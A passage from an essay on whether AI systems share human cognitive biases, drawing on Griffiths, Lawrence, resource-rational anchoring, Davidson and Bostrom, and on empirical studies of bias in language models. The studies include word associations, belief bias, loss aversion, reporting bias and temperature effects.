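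A human lifetime limits how much data a person can learn from. Griffiths puts a lifetime of experience at well under a million hours. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for a million hours would hear 9 billion words. He puts GPT-3's training text at over 400 billion tokens, more than 40 times as many. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so humans need strong inductive biases that point towards the right answers, whereas an engineer can often collect more data instead.

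The length of a learner's life also affects how willing it should be to try new things. Suppose a diner knows a restaurant worth 6 points of enjoyment, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. With one dinner left, the familiar place is better, at 6 against an average of 5. With two dinners left, the diner should try the new place first. That dinner averages 5 and the next averages 8, because the diner returns if the new place was good and otherwise goes back to the old one. The total is 13, against 12 for two familiar dinners. Griffiths therefore expects people to explore less as they age. If a thousand copies of a program share what they learn, one copy can try the unfamiliar option for all of them, so even a copy with a single choice left has a reason to explore.

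Griffiths illustrates limited computation with Go and the Rubik's cube. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. He attributes this to the systems choosing moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, whether or not the moves achieve a subgoal a person would recognise. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure and amount to a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side.

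Griffiths therefore disagrees with Minsky about subgoals. He thinks minds need them because their computation is limited, and that a mind with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. For most hard problems, however, no real machine has enough. A table covering every position of the Rubik's cube would need about 43 quintillion entries. Programs that solve the cube quickly often use a subgoal. They first reach a position from which they can finish using only half turns of the four side faces and any turns of the top and bottom. Most people instead aim to finish a side or layer first. So a machine may set subgoals as people do but choose ones that look strange to us.

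### Minds that cannot be copied

People can't copy experience from brain to brain, so they depend on language, teaching and institutions. Griffiths describes this as a computation spread over many people. In his model, each person holds a single hypothesis, and each generation tends to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained the data. If the evidence makes one theory 70 per cent likely and its rival 30 per cent, a large population ends up split roughly 70 to 30. Each person then looks overconfident, although the population represents the uncertainty correctly. A single program can keep both theories and weight them, so it doesn't need to be overconfident in this way.

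The computer scientist Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, quantifies the limit with an "embodiment factor", the rate at which a system computes divided by the rate at which it communicates. By "embodiment" he means being locked in with one's own thoughts rather than having limbs and senses. A desktop computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of about 10. Lawrence estimates a person's factor at about 10¹⁶, assuming that simulating a brain would take a billion billion operations a second and that a person communicates about 100 bits a second.

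Lawrence (2026) expresses the comparison in time, giving 20 minutes for a machine and 5 billion years for a human. According to the course notes *R255*, this is how long each would need to communicate one second's worth of computation. The earlier factors correspond to about 10 seconds and 320 million years, so the estimates are very rough, but in both versions the human time is more than a hundred trillion times the machine's.

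A language model that answers in words falls between a person and a desktop computer. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, so the model performs over 10 billion operations for every bit it sends. In conversation, its situation is therefore closer to ours than a desktop computer's is. But engineers can copy all its parameters to another machine, which nobody can do with a brain.

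Lawrence suggests that this isolation forces each person to keep a model of others and guess at their intentions, since people can share only a tiny fraction of their thoughts. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who presents motives in the best light, and he is not surprised that our picture of ourselves is somewhat dishonest. He acknowledges that these ideas are speculative. If they are right, machines that could inspect each other's internal states would have less reason to read intentions into behaviour or to flatter themselves.

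### Anchoring as a saving

Anchoring shows how a bias could shrink when computation takes less time and fewer resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a given brain as the one whose expected value most exceeds the value of the time and mental resources it uses. They take this standard from AI researchers, who developed it for programs on limited hardware, so it applies to machines too, although each step of computation takes them a different amount of time and resources.

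On this account, someone who has just read a number (the anchor) starts from it and makes small adjustments towards a more plausible answer. Each adjustment takes time, and the error it removes shrinks from a lot at first to very little later. At some point another adjustment isn't worth the time, so the person stops with an estimate that is still too close to the anchor.

For example, let the first guess be off by 30, let each step remove a fifth of the remaining error, and let *c* be the cost of a step, in the same units as the error. After *n* steps the total cost is

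30 × 0.8ⁿ + *c* · *n*

and the best number of steps is the one that makes this total smallest.

| Cost per step | Best number of steps | Error left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

A step is worth taking only while a fifth of the remaining error exceeds the penalty for taking it, so the best stopping point always leaves an error of between four and five times that penalty. A mind with a tenth of the penalty per step ends up with roughly a tenth of the bias. If the true value is a whole number and both minds round their answers to whole numbers, rounding removes an error of 0.4 but not an error of 4.

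The estimator only needs to have learned from many similar questions how many steps are usually worth taking. It cannot know that it is exactly 30 too high, or it would correct its answer at once. If the anchor is 60 away from the truth and the estimator takes its usual nine steps, an error of 8.1 remains, so a more distant anchor produces a larger bias.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the account in two experiments. People adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it. This supports the idea that people trade effort against accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they balance the two optimally, because anyone who tried harder when more was at stake would show the same trend.

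The calculation comes close to establishing a limit in principle. Any system that refines a first guess in steps, and uses time or other resources for each step, should stop before it has removed all the error. But the remaining error has no minimum size, because it shrinks in proportion to the resources each step uses. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that looks up the answer, or one that starts from its own knowledge and ignores the number in the question. And a machine that uses almost no resources for each step could still anchor for other reasons, such as having learned from people who anchor.

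### When machines face human limits

Machines also use electricity, hardware and time to compute. The amount of anchoring depends on the resources each step takes relative to how much an error matters. If a machine's steps take a tenth of the resources a person's do, but people use it for questions where errors matter a tenth as much, the best number of steps is again nine and the remaining error is again 4.0. More efficient computation removes the bias only if someone uses it to take more steps, and a company that answers millions of trivial questions has good reason to stop early.

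Some tasks subject machines to several human limits at once. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which has limited power, must make its own decisions and can exchange little information with Earth. A program that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few examples before the user loses patience. He expects such systems to resemble people more closely than machines without these limits.

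Engineers can also impose scarce data on purpose. In metalearning, or learning to learn, an inner process trains a network on many small tasks, each with few examples. An outer process adjusts the network's starting parameters so that it does well on every task after only brief training. Griffiths compares the outer process to evolution and the inner one to learning within a lifetime. The network acquires a strong inductive bias suited to whatever tasks the engineers chose. A network that learned to learn from radar echoes would need a strong bias, as people do, but its bias might have little in common with theirs.

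A more basic objection is that many human biases may be inefficient. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect, because evolution and learning are themselves limited, and they consider it too early to say how close people come. In one line of research they review, people's planning achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and agreed with the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual judgements, people collected more evidence than they should have before deciding, although the usual criticism is that people think too little. A machine under the same limits would have a reason to share only the human shortcuts that are efficient.

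It is also hard to tell which biases save mental resources and which don't. Lieder and Griffiths recommend that when a model fails to match people's behaviour, researchers should revise its assumptions about the resources that thinking uses and try again. That is a sensible way to discover how the mind works, and they present their approach as a method, not as a new standard for judging people. But with enough freedom to choose those assumptions, a researcher could make almost any bias look like a way to save resources. The account can be used to predict something about machines only when someone has measured the resource use independently.

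Probability matching is one case with a definite prediction. If one of two levers wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the best policy is always to pull the first. People often pull it only about 70 per cent of the time, which wins on only 58 per cent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). According to an analysis that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people match probabilities when they imagine a single outcome and act on it, and a single outcome is enough if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. A robot that takes a second to move its arm but can simulate an outcome in a millisecond is far outside that range, so it should simulate many outcomes before each pull and show much less of the bias.

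### What we could recognise as a mind

Both of these arguments start from the problems a mind has to solve. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, starts from what it takes to understand a mind. To work out what a stranger's words mean, we need to know what the stranger believes, but we learn most of what people believe from their words. He argued that we have to start by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs about our shared surroundings are true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson later called the name a misnomer because he saw the assumption as a condition for understanding anyone, not as a kindness.

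In his example, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are similar boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. The companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more plausibly uses the word "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat. We can attribute an error to him only because we agree with him about so much else, including that a boat is there.

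Davidson used this reasoning against the idea that different peoples might have entirely different systems of concepts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he associated such systems with languages, so that two systems differ only if nobody can translate between their languages. But he argued that if we cannot translate any of a creature's noises, we have no good reason to call them a language. If we also assume that nothing has beliefs unless someone could interpret it, it follows that every creature with beliefs is largely right by our standards. That would seem to rule out a mind with thoroughly alien biases.

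A hypothetical AI runs a harbour. It forecasts tides and traffic better than any harbour master and brings every ship in safely, but about one day in 200 it leaves the best berth empty. Nobody can explain this by the weather, the cargo, the maintenance schedule or anything else the staff have a word for.

Davidson's principle allows this. The staff agree with the system about ships, tides and berths on 199 days out of 200, which is enough agreement to count the disagreement on the remaining day as a mistake. Most biases are similarly small departures. A system could reverse every human bias that psychologists have measured and still agree with us that water is wet, that Paris is in France and that budgets have to add up. So the principle rules out a mind that is wrong about nearly everything, but it allows almost the whole range of possible biases.

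In a harder version of the case, nobody can match the system's internal states to ships or tides. It sorts the world into thousands of categories like "grue", for which we have no words, and it still runs the harbour perfectly. We explain a person's action by pairing a belief with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. For the harbour system, we could find either no such pairs or so many equally good ones that choosing between them would be arbitrary.

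A follower of Davidson can reply that the harbour system then has no beliefs and is just an elaborate instrument. On this view, belief is a pattern that interpretation brings out, so there can be no beliefs that no interpreter could ever find. The obvious answer is that the system brings ships in safely. Such skill at prediction and action is evidence of a mind, and we can observe it without translating anything. Minsky also saw no point in calling stones intelligent if nobody could say how their intelligence resembles ours, but he looked for the ability to solve new, hard problems quickly, which the harbour system could have.

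The argument therefore limits what minds can exist only if we accept that anything we could never interpret has no beliefs. Otherwise it limits our ability to recognise minds. This choice matters less for the study of biases, because a bias score compares two answers, whether or not there are beliefs behind them. The staff could measure how often the berth stays empty, and find out what makes that more likely, without settling whether the system believes anything about it.

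### Possible minds and possible goals

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed studying "the space of possible minds". According to Ball (2022), he wanted this study to draw on what researchers had learned about animals and computers. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the animals and people that have lived on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build. Human minds would occupy a small part of it.

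The size of the space of possible minds is little evidence of how much biases can vary. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. But adding instructions that do nothing can turn one program into infinitely many that all behave the same. Infinitely many minds could also share a bias, just as infinitely many even numbers are divisible by two.

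A designer can build a mind without anchoring from a system that has it. Suppose a capable system allocates 40 per cent of a budget when the question mentions no number and 60 per cent when it mentions a high one. A program can ask the system both versions of the question and compare the answers. If the program reports 40, it has removed the anchoring. If it subtracts the difference of 20 from 40 and reports 20, it has reversed the bias. The combined system is as capable as before on questions without a number, and it needs about twice as much computation on the others. The same method works for any bias that someone can detect and undo in the answers, so in principle an intelligent system need not have any such bias. The method doesn't work for the inductive biases behind a system's general competence, because a program that reversed all the system's predictions would be wrong most of the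 time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about goals, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely any actual method of building AI is to produce a particular goal. Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would come to value certain things, such as the welfare of others. Bostrom can accept this because his definition of intelligence doesn't require rationality in that fuller sense.

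Whether the thesis applies to a bias depends on whether the bias is part of an agent's goals or its skill. Someone who simply minds losses twice as much as gains has an unusual goal by the standard of expected value. An agent that minds losses half as much as gains would accept a bet with a 40 per cent chance of winning 10 pounds and a 60 per cent chance of losing 10. It values the bet at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1 pound, although the bet loses 2 pounds on average. Both agents could be equally good at predicting and planning, so the thesis covers both this bias and its reversal.

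Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not cover an agent that refuses bets because it overestimates the chance of losing. That agent predicts badly, and Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence. A very capable agent could make such errors on a few topics but not on most. Framing effects are hard to classify. An agent that cares only about the outcome makes a mistake if its choice changes with the wording. One could suppose that the agent also has a goal concerning the wording, but any error could be explained as a goal in this way.

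Bostrom discusses an imaginary case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday. This indifference is both a goal and a bias, and it has no human counterpart. Parfit considered it irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could plan the rest of his week superbly.

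## Learning from human writing

Nonhuman minds need not share human errors, but language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and human biases left patterns in that text. A system that learns to predict the text learns those patterns too.

### How prediction copies a judgement

Suppose that a large collection of text contains many scenes in which someone chooses between a sure gain and a gamble that is worth more on average. In 70 per cent of the scenes, the person takes the sure gain. If a model gives that choice a probability of *q*, its average penalty in pretraining is

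−0.7 · ln *q* − 0.3 · ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability given to the sure gain | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |

The penalty is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of people who took the sure gain. A model that followed expected value and gave the sure gain a probability of only 0.1 would predict the scenes much worse, so training adjusts the parameters to bring the model's probability closer to the human share. If a user later asks the model which option it would take, the same parameters produce the answer.

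The model can learn to refuse the gamble as long as people's refusals appear in the text, even if it has nothing like the fear or caution that caused them. If a bias never affects what people write, as with a small delay in pressing a button, the model has no examples of it to copy.

### Early evidence from word associations

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words using two keys. They are usually faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for the same associations in GloVe, a program much simpler than a language model. GloVe turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects which other words occur near it, so words with similar neighbours get similar lists. The lists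 Caliskan and her colleagues used came from 840 billion words of text, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

The test scores a word by taking its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracting its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. If "rose" averages 0.5 with the pleasant words and 0.3 with the unpleasant, it scores 0.2. If "wasp" averages 0.25 and 0.4, it scores −0.15. A consistent gap between the scores of flowers and insects counts as a bias.

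GloVe reproduced many human associations. Some were harmless, such as the association of insects with unpleasant words, and others were prejudices about race or gender. Some were accurate, such as the association of women's names with occupations in which many women work. A program that learns only from which words occur together cannot distinguish prejudices from accurate associations.

Bryson (2016), one of the researchers, explained the result by arguing that a word's meaning is how people use it, so a system that learns the use also learns the prejudice. In the title of their first draft, the researchers claimed that meanings learned in this way "necessarily contain human biases". The published title omits "necessarily", which fits the evidence better because the experiment used text that already contained human associations. Caliskan and colleagues also suggested that people may acquire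 such biases from language, in which case people and programs would share them because both learned them from the same source.

### Belief and logic

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested how language models reason when logic conflicts with belief. Take the argument that all roses are plants, that some plants have thorns, and that some roses therefore have thorns. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the thorny plants might not include any roses. People often accept such arguments, but they are better at spotting the same mistake when the conclusion is absurd, such as that some roses are trees. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is a content effect, meaning that the subject of a problem influences how well people reason about it.

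Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They gave these problems to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief supported the same answer. The models also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer.

The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task. In this puzzle, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. People tend to choose D and 3, the two symbols in the rule. Realistic rules, such as an age limit for drinking alcohol, made the task easier for the models and for the people who took longest over it. But the models were generally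 more accurate than people. They chose the equivalent of D and 3 less often, though they more often chose a card like F, which cannot break the rule.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways in which models could have acquired content effects. They may have copied the faulty reasoning of the people who wrote the text. Or the bias may help with prediction, because most of what people write is believable. Suppose that a model has to predict which of two conclusions comes next, and that 95 per cent of the conclusions in its training text are believable. Its grasp of logic is right 80 per cent of the time and favours the absurd conclusion. The probability that the absurd one comes next is then

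0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

so the model should bet on the believable one. If its grasp of logic were right 99 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.84, and it should trust the logic. On the first explanation, removing bad arguments from the text would remove the bias. On the second, a model could acquire the bias from text in which nobody had ever reasoned badly, and would lose it by becoming better at logic. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text and objective to find out which features matter.

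Later studies found the effect in other models and tasks. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports belief bias in most of the models it tested, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found content effects across many rules of logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. The paper's own system avoids the problem by translating each argument into logical formulas and having a theorem prover judge them. Because the prover uses only the formulas, belief can affect the result only through the translation.

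### Surveys of recent models

The largest of these surveys, *The Bias is in the Details*, covers 45 models and eight biases. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, and the researchers varied the names, numbers and level of detail to make 27,500 prompts. They ran some models at several settings and collected 2,887,500 responses in all. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest average share of biased answers, at 17.8 per cent, and the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family had the highest, at 57.3 per cent.

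| Parameters of the Qwen2.5 model | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% |
| 3 billion | 40.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% |
| 14 billion | 33.7% |
| 32 billion | 30.6% |
| 72 billion | 30.6% |

Larger models generally predict text better, so if biases came only from copying what most people write, they should become more human as models grow, not simply fade. A possible reason they fade is that larger models also learn the arithmetic and logic that give the right answer. Differences in fine-tuning could also contribute, since these models were finished products.

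The biases varied widely. Models rarely showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. On framing, o4-mini gave a biased answer 5.9 per cent of the time, while the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 did so 84.2 per cent of the time. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but increased the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances explain.

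Some of these answers may not be errors. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one wearing overalls and the other smart clothes, and the question is who the therapist is. The survey counts the answer "the smartly dressed person" as biased because it treats both possibilities as equally likely. But suppose that half of electricians and 5 per cent of therapists wear overalls, and the rest wear smart clothes. The probability that the smartly dressed person is the therapist is then 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 95 per cent. As with GloVe's links between names and jobs, the answer relies on a stereotype that could be accurate. The survey also has no human answers to the same prompts, so it doesn't show whether people would score higher or lower than 17.8 per cent.

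The newest models in the survey date from the first half of 2025. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on nine biases, but some of these are also older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5. It tested them only in English, and warns that a model trained largely on Chinese text might behave differently in Chinese.

### Text that reports biases

Human writing describes biases as well as exhibiting them. Textbooks and popular psychology explain what people get wrong and what they should do instead, so a model can learn either the mistake or its correction. In one of the survey's examples, Gemma 2 was asked whether to fly after news of a plane crash, and it replied that such stories are anecdotes and that flying is one of the safest ways to travel. In another, it was asked which of two men was more likely to be a photographer. It said that clothes do not determine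 a person's profession, but then chose the man with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied how models respond to reports of what people do, using hundreds of separate runs of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In some runs, the researchers told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and gave three similar examples. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

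When the sure amount was 10, all the options had the same value, and the models followed the reported human preference in 37.5 per cent of runs. When it was 5, following the preference meant giving up half the value, and the models did so in 17 per cent of runs. Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that following the preference is not necessarily irrational, because people might have had an unknown reason to prefer one currency.

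The second experiment removed that justification by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who regards the currencies as equal would take the larger sum, so the choice reveals no preference for Tenits. It shows only that a Tana is worth no more than 12/11 of a Tenit to these people. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as before. In its explanations, GPT-4o treated the choices as a preference for that currency in every run.

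The other experiments measured loss aversion. The models could accept or reject bets with equal chances of winning 6 dollars and losing a smaller or larger amount. If a model accepts a possible loss of 4 dollars but rejects one of 5, it weighs losses between 6/5 and 6/4 times as heavily as gains, and Yechiam and Tarabeih record the midpoint, 1.35. A value of 1 means no loss aversion.

Yechiam and Tarabeih gave each model the abstract of one of three papers that combine many earlier studies of loss aversion. On average, people weighed losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains according to Brown and colleagues, 1.31 times according to Walasek and colleagues, and 1.07 times according to Yechiam and Zeif. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third, and the number of bets it accepted after the second was in between. Qwen2.5 followed the same order, but its ratios ranged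 only from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its ratio was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the third. GPT-4o was therefore most loss-averse after reading the paper that reported the strongest loss aversion, although that paper also described it as a disproportionate tendency that costs people money. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

However, the prompt with the abstracts told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that obeyed might reasonably interpret the question as asking how people in the paper would choose. An experiment without this instruction gave a similar result. Qwen2.5 weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains when given a report that people in a fictitious study were loss-averse, and about 0.94 times as heavily when given a report that they sought gains.

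Whether the fictitious study had 10,583 participants or 43 made no difference. The share who accepted an even bet was 25 per cent in one report and 65 per cent in the other. Even 43 people are enough to detect a difference this large, because the standard error of a share among them is at most 8 percentage points, so the result need not be the failure of statistical reasoning that Yechiam and Tarabeih see in it.

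These experiments changed only the prompt, not the models' parameters. They show that a trained model tends to follow reports of human behaviour that it has just read. This makes it more plausible that similar reports shaped the model during training, but doesn't show that they did. With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o weighed losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains, although its training text presumably included many claims that people weigh losses about twice as heavily. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in such reports.

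### What writers leave out

People seldom write down what everyone knows, so how often they mention things can differ from how often those things happen. This gap is called reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found "green banana" 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. A learner that relied on these phrases alone would estimate that only 19 per cent of bananas are yellow.

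If nine in ten bananas are yellow, writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green as when it is yellow. For example, they might mention it for 39 per cent of green bananas and 1 per cent of yellow ones. Out of 1,000 bananas, that gives 39 mentions of green and 9 of yellow. A learner that worked out these rates could recover the true share of yellow bananas from the same text.

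Paik and colleagues asked people to rate how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the distorted colour frequencies in text than to people's ratings. Human text can therefore also move a model away from human judgement, because people have seen the objects that the text describes and the model has not.

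*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. Counting phrases identified the most typical colour of 36.3 per cent of the objects, and the earlier models did about as well. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 64.9 per cent after seeing five examples. It reached 80.8 per cent on objects with a single typical colour, which writers have the least reason to mention. The larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people and slightly less with the phrase counts. They may have used longer passages, or learned that a word like "most" signals the usual case.

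A larger model can correct for an omission only if the missing fact has left some trace elsewhere in its training data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studied models trained on pictures and their captions. Caption writers systematically leave out certain kinds of information, and the models did poorly on the kinds of reasoning that need it. When caption writers were given different instructions, they included more of that information. The bias is therefore a causal constraint that depends on what engineers ask people to write down.

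### Whose biases

Even without such omissions, a model trained on all available text would not learn the biases of an average human, because some populations write far more of it than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a collection of text in 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

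The number of languages in a data set does not show whose lives the text describes. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language data sets, found that the United States, the United Kingdom and India account for about half of the English data sets whose countries it could identify. It could not establish which country 74 per cent of the data sets in its core collection represent. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted a large collection of web pages by region. At most 5 per cent of the documents for the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa were in the main local languages other than English, compared with 76 per cent for Central Asia.

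*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) examined which people language models resemble. On cognitive tasks, the models most closely matched people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance fell steeply with a population's distance from these societies (a correlation of −0.70), so distance accounts for about half of the variation. On broader psychological measures, the models' answers were unusual compared with those of people around the world. A model can therefore share one group's biases while differing greatly from another's.

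The imbalance in the text does not fully explain the models' biases. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave 25 recent models the World Values Survey, which has recorded moral beliefs in 100 countries. Most gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, far from those of most national populations. But the models differed widely from one another, which would be surprising if their answers depended only on the similar text they learned from.

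### Many writers in one model

A person has one set of biases, but a model has to predict the words of millions of writers. It can predict more accurately by working out what kind of person is writing. Suppose that half of all writers are cautious and take a particular gamble 20 per cent of the time, while the other half are bold and take it 90 per cent of the time. Without information about the writer, the best prediction is 55 per cent, which fits neither group. If the writer then takes one such gamble in the passage, the probability that the writer is bold rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent, and the best prediction for the next gamble rises to 77 per cent.

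On this view, a model learns to imitate a whole population of writers and has no single human-like level of caution. A bias score measures its behaviour under one prompt, and a prompt that suggests a different writer can change that behaviour. This would explain why Qwen2.5 was loss-averse when its prompt described loss-averse people and slightly gain-seeking when its prompt described the opposite, though the model could also simply have been following the prompt.

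The population also includes invented characters. Writers have imagined misers, saints, aliens and machines, and Parfit, a philosopher, imagined a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. A model that has learned from such texts can write in that man's voice. Human imagination limits the range of characters in the text, but that range is wider than the range of actual human biases. Developers usually fine-tune a model to speak mostly as one assistant, so its everyday behaviour covers much less of this range.

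### How firmly the text limits difference

A perfect predictor of human writing would give every continuation the same probability as human writers do, so on any prompt that resembles its training text, it would show the biases of the people who write such passages. Real models are imperfect predictors, and training corrects their errors only in proportion to how often those errors come up. If a situation accounts for one token in a billion and the model's penalty for poor predictions there is 5 higher than necessary, its average penalty rises by only 0.000000005. The training text therefore constrains a model closely in common situations and hardly at all in very rare ones.

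A model can also combine human biases in ways that people do not. Suppose some people score 0.2 on both anchoring and loss aversion, and the rest score 0.8 on both. A model that scores 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other is within the human range on each bias, but it is 0.6 away from the nearest person. Thirty biases can combine in an enormous number of ways, and learning from human writing would prevent the unusual combinations only if the writing showed which biases occur together in the same person. Most passages provide little evidence of this because they show a writer making only one or two judgements.

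A model can amplify a bias even if it learns only what is in the text. In the scenes with the sure gain, a perfect predictor gives that option a probability of 0.7, but if it always outputs the most probable answer, it chooses the sure gain every time. Developers control how strongly the model favors probable answers with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one.

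| Temperature | Share of answers that take the sure gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| 0 | 100% |

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and *CogBias* both used a temperature of 0, and *The Bias is in the Details* tested many of its models only at 0.2. At such low temperatures, a model can look much more biased than the people it learned from, even if its probabilities match theirs exactly. This difference in the size of the bias disappears when one compares the probabilities.

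*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that amplification is typical and that cleaner training text is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. In one study it cites, models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard American English who said the same things. The stereotypes behind these judgements were more negative than anything people now openly express. However, people may write things they would not say to a researcher, so this comparison does not show how far the models went beyond their training text. Amplification also does not always happen. In the experiment with the abstracts, GPT-4o's loss aversion stayed below the figure of 1.96 it had just read.

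Marin-Llobet and colleagues also describe biases that could not have come directly from the text. In one experiment, models selected candidates from invented groups of equal quality and came to favour some groups over others. This can happen, for example, when a manager hires from the first group that provides a good worker and never learns that the other groups are just as good. People can make the same mistake, so a bias that is absent from the text may still be one that humans share. Similarly, nobody had written about invented currencies such as Tenits before the experiment, but the models treated them according to a familiar pattern of following other people's choices.

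Language models' preference for text written by language models is a better candidate for a difference in kind. Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider it unlikely that this preference came from the training data. It could still be a version of the human liking for the familiar, applied to a style of writing that no person had grown up with. If so, the model would have learned the general habit from human text, but something else would have to determine what is familiar to the model.

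Human biases can also move towards those of models. In hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Their decisions can then enter the text that later models learn from. The biases of models and people could therefore stay similar even while both moved away from earlier human biases.

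## Learning without human examples

Some AI systems learn from games against themselves, from problems whose answers a program can check, or from text that other models wrote. Studying their biases helps researchers tell which human-like biases in AI come from human writing and which have another cause.

### Chess from the rules alone

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Its parameters start random, so at first it favours no particular move. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game could continue and usually finds a slightly better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final result more accurately. A better network improves the next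 search, and the cycle repeats.

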